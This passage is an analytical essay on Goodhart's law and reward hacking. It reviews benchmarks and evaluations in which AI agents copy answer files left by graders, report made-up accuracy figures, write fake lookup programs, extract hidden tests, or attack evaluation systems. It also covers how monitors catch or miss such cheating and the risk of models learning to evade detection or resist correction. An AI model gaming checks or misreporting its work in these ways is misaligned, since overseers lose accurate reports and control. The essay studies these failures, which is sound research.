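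A drop like this can come with only a small gain in the proxy. Suppose an agent always chooses the highest-scoring option it can carry out. Its best honest option has U = 10 and V = 10, and a harder option has U = 10.1 and V = −5. When the agent becomes just capable enough for the harder option, its score rises by 0.1 and the true value falls by 15.

Monitoring the proxy may not reveal a decline in true reward. When Pan and colleagues let agents control a car's acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed about the same while true reward fell. Whether true reward falls can also depend on how one measures capability. In Riverraid, agents trained with too little weight on smooth movement first gained true reward and then lost it as training continued, but larger networks caused no such fall. Most of the proxies were not obviously bad, since all except average speed in the merging simulation correlated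 positively with true reward.

In one of the Riverraid cases, greater capability increased the true reward, which was the game's score. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on which quantity is the goal. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* instead used cost as the proxy and health as the goal in its insulin simulation.

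All these agents were small networks trained for a single simulation. Pan and colleagues later tested failure detectors on only 10 to 23 policies per proxy. With so few policies, a steep but continuous decline between two network sizes could look like a jump.

### Coding agents that pass the visible tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend among modern coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents can see and run tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, and a hidden test might require both in one query. If U is the share of visible tests that a program passes and V is the share of hidden tests it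 passes, their "reward hacking gap" is the error X = U − V.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so U was close to its maximum and barely differed between them. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. With U nearly constant, a smaller gap means a higher V, so true quality rose with capability on these tasks.

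A gap can come from gaming or from honest failure, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap as evidence of gaming. One agent did exploit the tests, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent that tries honestly and can't make its features work together also has a gap. Stronger models may have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, whether or not they are less inclined to exploit the tests.

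The largest gaps grew much faster with the size of the task. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks had large gaps and some long tasks had small ones.

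Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs didn't remove the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th percentile often grew as the search continued, so here too the typical result is a poor guide to the most severe failures.

### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Hidden tests can show that a program is bad, but not how it got its score. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) therefore logged the commands 13 models ran and the files they accessed while working on data processing and similar tasks. In some runs, the agent copied the answers from a file that the grader had left beside the inputs. In another run, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy, but it submitted an empty model file and made-up figures.

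Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Among OpenAI's models, they rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which also completed more tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks of any model (88.5%) with no recorded exploits, so capability alone can't explain the differences.

Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base, but DeepSeek trained the first mainly on example answers and the second by reinforcement learning. Their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, respectively. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to its earlier value. They left open whether the rate rises smoothly during training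 or jumps at certain points, so their results don't show whether the change is gradual.

When six models were allowed to reason for longer, every model's average exploit rate rose, though for half of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which longer reasoning led to fewer exploits.

Thaman reports two results that look like thresholds. When agents had to complete several steps in sequence, exploits were rare for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. A plausible reason for the jump is that the fifth step is the first that an agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. But the evidence for a jump is thin. Each model attempted only five sequences of each length, and if every sequence counts once, the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five comes from about five sequences out of 65.

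The other result comes from harder versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities for exploits. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman describes this as a complexity threshold, but two levels of difficulty are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. Given the number of runs, a recorded rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

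In tests of newer models, cheating shows no clear trend with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers five models on tasks that require breaking into a simulated computer system within set rules. All five sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. According to The Decoder, the rates over 475 runs per model were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the three GPT models are small enough to be chance.

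*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reports mixed results. In a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks have no honest solution, showed the same trend except among Claude models.

Such figures count different things, so combining them into one trend would be a mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026), for instance, planted shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in more than half of all runs.

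| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Scored steps with a logged exploit, 13 models | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat, five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Runs with reward hacking where a shortcut was available, seven agents combined | 57.1% |
| Cursor, as Rogero reports | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer, one model | 63% |

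*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling such rates and draws no general conclusion from them about the effect of scale.

Harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A table of cheating rates would count this as one attempt, the same as a web search for the answer.

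### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

To learn whether cheating grows with capability, researchers need a measure of capability that cheating doesn't affect. METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models, could not get one for GPT-5.6 Sol. It normally reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. During testing, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, or wrote submissions designed to reveal the hidden tests.

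METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

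The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's capability is about 24 times the lowest, so the model's position on a plot of cheating against capability depends on how one treats cheating. How its cheating compares with that of other models also depends on the test. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same software, while in AISI's tests the model cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4.

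### What reduces these failures

Closing known loopholes works well. Thaman restricted the files that agents could read, protected the grading code and checked each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

Instructions had less consistent effects. Prompts about the validity of results lowered the hacking rate in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced exploits by telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or by letting them give up, but some exploits remained.

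Monitoring also has mixed results. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Their detectors did well on some of the five tasks, but each was close to chance on at least one. AISI found that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI believes it has kept undetected cheating out of its published results by combining an automated monitor with manual review of transcripts.

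Developers catch some failures after training. Rogero describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model, used to train a "nerdy" personality, that gave higher scores to answers mentioning such creatures. Later models trained on those answers also mentioned them unusually often. The error was easy to see and did little harm.

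METR finds the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring detected it and worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It says a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. A falling rate of recorded cheating would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how well the monitoring works.

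### Random error or another way to get the score?

In tests that a program either passes or fails, an honest success has U = 1 and V = 1, so the error X = U − V is 0. A successful exploit that does none of the work has U = 1 and V = 0, so the error is 1. These errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed. But selection keeps the runs that pass, and among those X = 1 − V, so the error is not independent of quality but completely determined by it.

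Most of the logged exploits also relied on particular openings rather than on random noise in the tests. In Thaman's experiment, restricting file access and similar measures removed 88% of the exploits. Hiding an answer file would make no difference if a test sometimes passed broken programs by chance. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of the exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. The gap in *SpecBench* is less clear-cut, since part of it comes from ordinary unfinished or badly designed programs.

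An exploit can still be described as a rare output of the base model, so the earlier calculation for rare failures applies, but the exploit's probability depends on the model. Suppose that a weak agent finds an exploit once in 10,000 runs, a stronger agent finds it once in 10, and the same scoring rule always gives it the highest score. Best-of-10 then selects the exploit 0.1% of the time with the weak agent and 65% of the time with the stronger one. Several thousand runs of the weak agent might not contain the exploit at all.

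## Do light tails or gradual decline answer the informal worry?

A developer who measures light-tailed errors and a gradual decline on one model might conclude that optimizing an imperfect proxy is safe. Kwa and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, though the results make it easy to draw. We can judge it by splitting average quality into parts that match the premises of the informal worry.

Call a plan familiar if it resembles the plans on which people have checked the ratings, and unfamiliar otherwise. If w is the share of unfamiliar plans among those rated at least t, then

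E[V | U ≥ t] = (1 − w)·F + w·N,

where F is the average quality of the familiar plans that pass the threshold and N is the average quality of the unfamiliar ones.

The first premise is only that ratings differ from quality somewhere. The second is that strong optimization leads to outcomes the proxy rates too highly, and when the error is random noise, its effect appears in F. The third is that a capable optimizer reaches situations nobody checked, which is a claim about w. The fourth is that the goal is often poorly met in those situations, which is a claim about N.

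If quality and error are independent and standard normal among familiar plans, F is about 2.7 at a threshold of 5. Suppose there are also a few unfamiliar plans that mislead the raters, each with a rating of 10 and a quality of −10.

| Misleading plans among all plans | Misleading plans among those that pass | Average quality of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | −1.5 |
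| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | −7.9 |

F is 2.7 in every row. Every misleading plan has an error of exactly 20, so the error's upper tail is still as thin as a normal distribution's. If a developer applies a theorem about independent, light-tailed error to the familiar plans, the theorem gives the right F but no information about w or N.

### What light tails do answer

Drake Thomas, who wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* with Kwa, says in the essay that he first took Goodhart's law to mean that if a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, "hard enough optimization for the proxy won't get you what you wanted". Normal error is a counterexample to this general claim. If quality and error are independent and have equal variances, each extra point of rating brings half a point of quality, however high the rating. Thomas writes that such a proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

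The second premise is still true in this example, because a plan rated 6 is overrated by 3 points on average, and a plan rated 60 by 30 points. But it doesn't follow from the winner being overrated that the winner is bad. The premise is false only in some cases, such as when quality has a sufficiently heavier tail than error, so that the average error among the top plans falls back to the average across all plans.

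In a forum discussion of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, one commenter imagined an agency that wants fewer mosquitoes and has only noisy counts from each county. The agency would spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but mosquito numbers would still fall. The commenter found it more plausible that the effort would fail because someone under strong pressure to lower the counts bribed the surveyors. Better instruments would reduce the misspending but wouldn't stop the bribery.

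A developer can also reduce random error by using more raters. Suppose each rater's error averages zero and exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for large x. One rater then overrates a plan by more than 10 points about one time in a thousand. The average of 100 independent raters does so about one time in ten million, usually because a single rater is wrong by about 1,000 points. The tail of the average still falls like x⁻³, so averaging makes large errors rarer without making the tail light. The median is much less prone to large errors, because it is more than 10 points too high only if about half the raters make errors that large at once, which has a probability far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

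These figures hold only if the raters' errors are independent. A commenter who suggested averaging pointed out that people who rate something separately still tend to make related mistakes. If a plan contains a trick that works on everyone, neither the average nor the median will reveal it.

### The dispute over independence

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* welcomed the mathematics but found it implausible that error is independent of quality. According to the reviewer, people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy may track the goal well in the domain they chose it for, but be unrelated or even opposed to the goal elsewhere. For example, an expert can ordinarily tell whether a research plan is good, but may fail if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect this effect to resemble independent noise.

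The reviewer also suggested a more realistic model, in which the optimizer learns an approximation of the proxy and optimizes that instead. The total error would then include the difference between the approximation and the proxy, and measuring the proxy's own errors would not detect this difference.

Another commenter criticized the essay's practical advice. Thomas and Kwa recommend that anyone who selects AI-generated plans by their ratings have at least one of the following:

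- a reason to believe that the rating errors are light-tailed;
- a reason why training on feedback will differ importantly from selecting for high ratings;
- an explanation of why dependence between error and quality will help.

The commenter objected that light tails offer little reassurance without an argument for independence. The advice then amounts to having some other reason to expect success, which makes it of little use. The objection goes slightly too far, because the theorems about heavy-tailed scores under a KL penalty don't require independence. Evidence of heavy tails would therefore still be a useful warning, even though evidence of light tails is not enough for reassurance.

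Thomas replied that independence "is absolutely a strong assumption", but expected similar results to hold under much weaker ones. Thomas thought it plausible that catastrophic Goodhart can't occur if the error is light-tailed at every level of quality and quality itself is reasonably well behaved. The example in which only some plans have noisy ratings shows that these conditions aren't enough. Kwa and colleagues later acknowledged that the obvious ways to weaken independence make their theorem false.

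Selection won't make things worse than at the start if a better plan is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given threshold. The proof for independent error uses independence only to establish this weaker condition, so anyone who could show it directly would not need independence or light tails. But the reviewer's example of manipulation violates the condition, because a manipulative plan is worse than an honest one and more likely to get a top rating. Defending the condition would require showing that such plans are rare or unsuccessful, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

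Thomas and Kwa note that dependence might sometimes help, because some very good plans are easy to evaluate. For example, a program can check a formal proof efficiently. The benefit comes mainly from rejecting invalid proofs, since rating the best plans accurately doesn't by itself prevent ordinary plans from getting the highest ratings by chance.

In another discussion, a commenter doubted that U = V + X naturally describes a bad proxy, because it suggests that the proxy always contains the goal plus some disturbance. Suppose the proxy U and the goal V are unrelated in an unfamiliar domain. The error X = U − V still exists, but it is not independent of V. If U and V have equal variances, its correlation with V is about −0.71. A coauthor of the theorem replied that the error has a natural meaning when the goal includes things that appear only outside the training data, or when the proxy rewards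 ways of tricking the overseer.

The equation is harmless because it only defines X. The commenter's example matters because, if rating and quality are unrelated among unfamiliar plans, N is the average quality of those plans, and a higher rating does not raise it.

### Is it bad to end up back at the start?

Under independence, catastrophic Goodhart means that the expected goal value returns to its level before optimization. One commenter objected that this isn't very bad, so "catastrophic" is misleading. An AI company might read the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm even in the worst case.

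One author replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. The authors assumed independence because they wanted to study random error, and that assumption rules out anything worse than the starting level. The author who replied considered what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure more important overall, but the theorem wasn't about it.

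The author also pointed out that the starting level may be bad. If a company relies on training to make a base model safe, ending up no better than the base model is a serious failure. For a system that can do almost anything, the average result of all its possible actions might be a world changed irreversibly and at random.

Doing no worse than the start is therefore more reassuring for some distributions than for others. With drafts from a chat model, the start is an ordinary draft. In their own application, Thomas and Kwa imagine drawing a random 10,000-bit document and conditioning on a high human rating. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ documents of that length, and nearly all are gibberish. A sample of any realistic size would contain neither a good plan nor a manipulative one, so it couldn't show which gets higher ratings.

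Whether unfamiliar outcomes are bad also depends on the goal, so the tail of the error doesn't determine it. Neth gives an example in which a proxy ignores part of the goal, but optimizing the proxy is still best. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is V = x + 2y, and the proxy is U = y. If neither x nor y can fall below 0, optimizing the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, so V is 10, its highest possible value.

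If the goal is V = 2x + y instead, the same optimization ends with V at 5, when 10 was possible. If both attributes started at 2, V would fall from 6 to 5. Under both goals, the error is bounded and the proxy omits x. The outcomes differ because the second goal gives more weight to x.

### What a gradual decline adds

Curves of true quality provide evidence that we can't get from tail measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tracked the gold score directly, so its curves reflect any dependence between error and quality and any unfamiliar outputs that the optimizer reached.

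OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This is good evidence against any version of the worry that predicts harm as soon as someone optimizes an imperfect proxy at all seriously.

A gradual decline can protect a developer who judges samples of output throughout training and stops once quality begins to fall. But the developer needs a way to measure true quality. In the experiments, the gold model's score counted as true quality by definition. If people can no longer tell good plans from persuasive ones, their ratings are only another proxy and could keep rising while true quality falls.

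The tested range is also small compared with what is possible. A model that always produced the highest-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would be about 1,340 nats from Llama. That sequence is harmless, and a large divergence isn't dangerous in itself, but results at 10 nats are weak evidence of what an optimizer might find at 1,000. Average curves can also hide sudden failures on individual tasks or in the next, more capable system.

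In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of its authors gives a different reason for valuing a gradual decline. The author expects real errors to have heavier tails than quality but not to be independent of it, so the result will depend mostly on the quality of outcomes with enormous errors. An outcome whose value people have overestimated by ten trillion points seems unlikely to be especially good. The author therefore opposes training AI systems to maximize a fixed reward of this kind.

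When someone asked why errors should have the heavier tail, the author answered that most metrics work only because people notice when a metric stops tracking what matters and improve it. A reward model that is as capable as the system it scores and is continually updated might have smaller errors. In this view, a slow decline helps by giving people time to fix the proxy, but it would offer little protection if nobody noticed it or if the system could prevent the correction.

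### Two mistakes in the inference

Heavy-tailed errors can make optimization fail, but they are not the only cause of failure. Showing that real reward models have light-tailed errors would therefore not show that optimizing them is safe.

The abstract of Kwa and colleagues' paper gives the favourable result for light-tailed error without mentioning that it depends on independence, then reports that the errors of the tested reward models look light-tailed. A reader of the abstract alone could reasonably take the two statements together as good news. The introduction adds the independence condition and warns that the errors probably don't meet it. The abstract of Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper could mislead readers in the same way.

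The other mistake is to assume that if a model fails, the argument behind it fails too. Independent noise models one part of the worry, the tendency to select overestimates. Thomas and Kwa chose it partly because more realistic assumptions would have been harder to handle. If optimization works well in that model, random error alone is not enough reason to expect harm. The model does not cover the argument about misleading plans, which has a different basis.

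People who hold the informal worry can also read too much into heavy tails. If every reward model turned out to have heavy-tailed error, a KL penalty alone couldn't be trusted and hard selection might gain nothing. Whether optimization led to outcomes worse than the starting point would still depend on what the outcomes with large errors are like.

### Can anything count against the worry?

Defenders of the worry can respond to every favourable result by saying that the model left out what matters. Noise turned out to be manageable, so they point to manipulation. Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm too weak in one respect and too strong in another, but kept the idea of proxy failure and looked for better conditions. The measured curves show only a mild decline, so defenders appeal to systems that don't exist yet. The worry may be true even if every attempt to formalize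 it has failed, but it may also be too vague for any result to count against it.

In one forum exchange, a commenter claimed that under enough pressure, error comes to dominate any attempt at optimization. When someone asked where the error was in AlphaGo, a program that learned to win at the board game Go, the commenter answered that such a program might seize power to get better at the game. With enough imagination, people can find a possible failure for any proxy, so the claim no longer distinguishes dangerous proxies from safe ones. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, another commenter complained that without independence, people can justify almost any prediction about what optimization will do.

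Developers have trained useful assistants on reward models known to be flawed, which is also evidence against the worry. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain this success, so something outside their theorems must be helping, and it might keep helping as systems improve.

How much a mild curve should reassure someone depends on what the worry predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the worry is correct. If mild curves on current models had a 20% chance of appearing if the worry is correct and a 95% chance if it is mistaken, seeing them should lower the person's estimate to 17%. But Arbital's version of the worry predicts that weak systems will usually behave well. If mild curves had an 80% chance of appearing under that version, the estimate should fall only to 46%. Bad results would also have supported Arbital's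 version less, raising the estimate to 80%, compared with 94% for the version that made mild curves unlikely.

Neth's work suggests a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness. Researchers normally replace a bad account of a phenomenon without abandoning the phenomenon, provided that the new account rules something out. The worry is already narrower, because its defenders can no longer claim that every imperfect proxy fails under enough optimization, or that an optimizer always harms what its proxy omits. To make it more than a general caution, they should use it to make predictions that could turn out false.

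### What the worry should predict

One way to test the informal worry is to have new raters judge the winning plans. If quality and rating error are normal with equal variances, plans rated 6 have an average quality of 3, and new, independent raters will give them an average rating of 3. But if a plan contains a trick that works on raters in general, its new rating will also be close to 6, even though a careful investigation finds that the plan is bad. If the worry is right, more of the error among winning plans will reappear in a second rating as optimization gets stronger. If most of the error disappeared, random noise would be the better explanation.

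The worry also implies that true quality will eventually fall if increasingly capable systems optimize the same unchanged proxy. Testing this would require researchers to keep the tasks and scoring rule fixed, including any loopholes, and to measure quality independently of the score. Existing comparisons of cheating across models give mixed results, and few keep enough of the setup fixed. If quality kept rising through many generations of much more capable systems, that would be strong evidence against the third and fourth premises, at least for the kind of task tested.

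If proxies stay useful because they are corrected, regularly revised proxies should do better than frozen ones, and the difference should grow with capability. A persistent lack of difference would count against the worry. Among outputs with the same proxy score, quality should also be lower for kinds of output that nobody checked when building the proxy. The clearest failure in Gui and colleagues' tests on mathematics came from an unusual input format, which fits this prediction, but one case is weak support.

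As systems get better at separating the things people value, the margin for error in the proxy shrinks. But one commenter argued that more capable systems may also learn human preferences more accurately, and that if the errors shrink faster than the margin, optimization gets safer. On this view, the harm from optimizing the proxy should fall over time when developers rebuild it for each generation of systems, whereas on the informal worry it should eventually rise, at least where people can't check the results.

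The charge that the worry is untestable is strongest for a system that would behave well until it could prevent people from correcting it. This part of the worry is very hard to test because good results before that point would be compatible with both safety and danger, and a bad result might come too late for people to respond. Researchers can still test some related questions, such as whether systems behave differently when they seem to be unobserved, but a record of good behaviour can't settle the matter alone.

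The table lists what each result supports and what someone would still have to show before using it to settle the worry either way.

| Result | What it supports | What the wider inference still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error with very thin tails (Kwa and colleagues) | Random error alone need not spoil hard selection | Evidence that misleading outputs are no more likely to get top scores than honest ones, including in more capable systems |
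| Independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail than quality (Kwa and colleagues) | Hard selection can lose all its gains | Evidence that high-error outcomes are worse than the starting point, or that the starting point is itself bad |
| Heavy-tailed scores under a KL penalty (Kwa and colleagues) | The penalty can't rule out policies that score highly through rare, huge errors | Evidence that training finds such policies and that they do harm |
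| Jointly normal goal and error (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | Some dependence is harmless if proxy and goal correlate positively | Evidence that the same joint distribution holds far into the tail |
| Light-tailed scores in open reward models (Kwa and colleagues) | The tested outputs gave no clear sign of extreme scores | Judgements of the top-scoring outputs, repeated for each new base model |
| Gradual decline in the gold score (Gao and colleagues) | Developers can stop near the peak if they can measure quality | A trustworthy measure of the real goal, and evidence about stronger optimization, individual tasks and later systems |
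| Harm from omitted attributes (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth) | Optimization can lower the goal even when errors are bounded | Evidence that the real goal depends heavily on what the proxy omits, and that the optimizer can sacrifice it |
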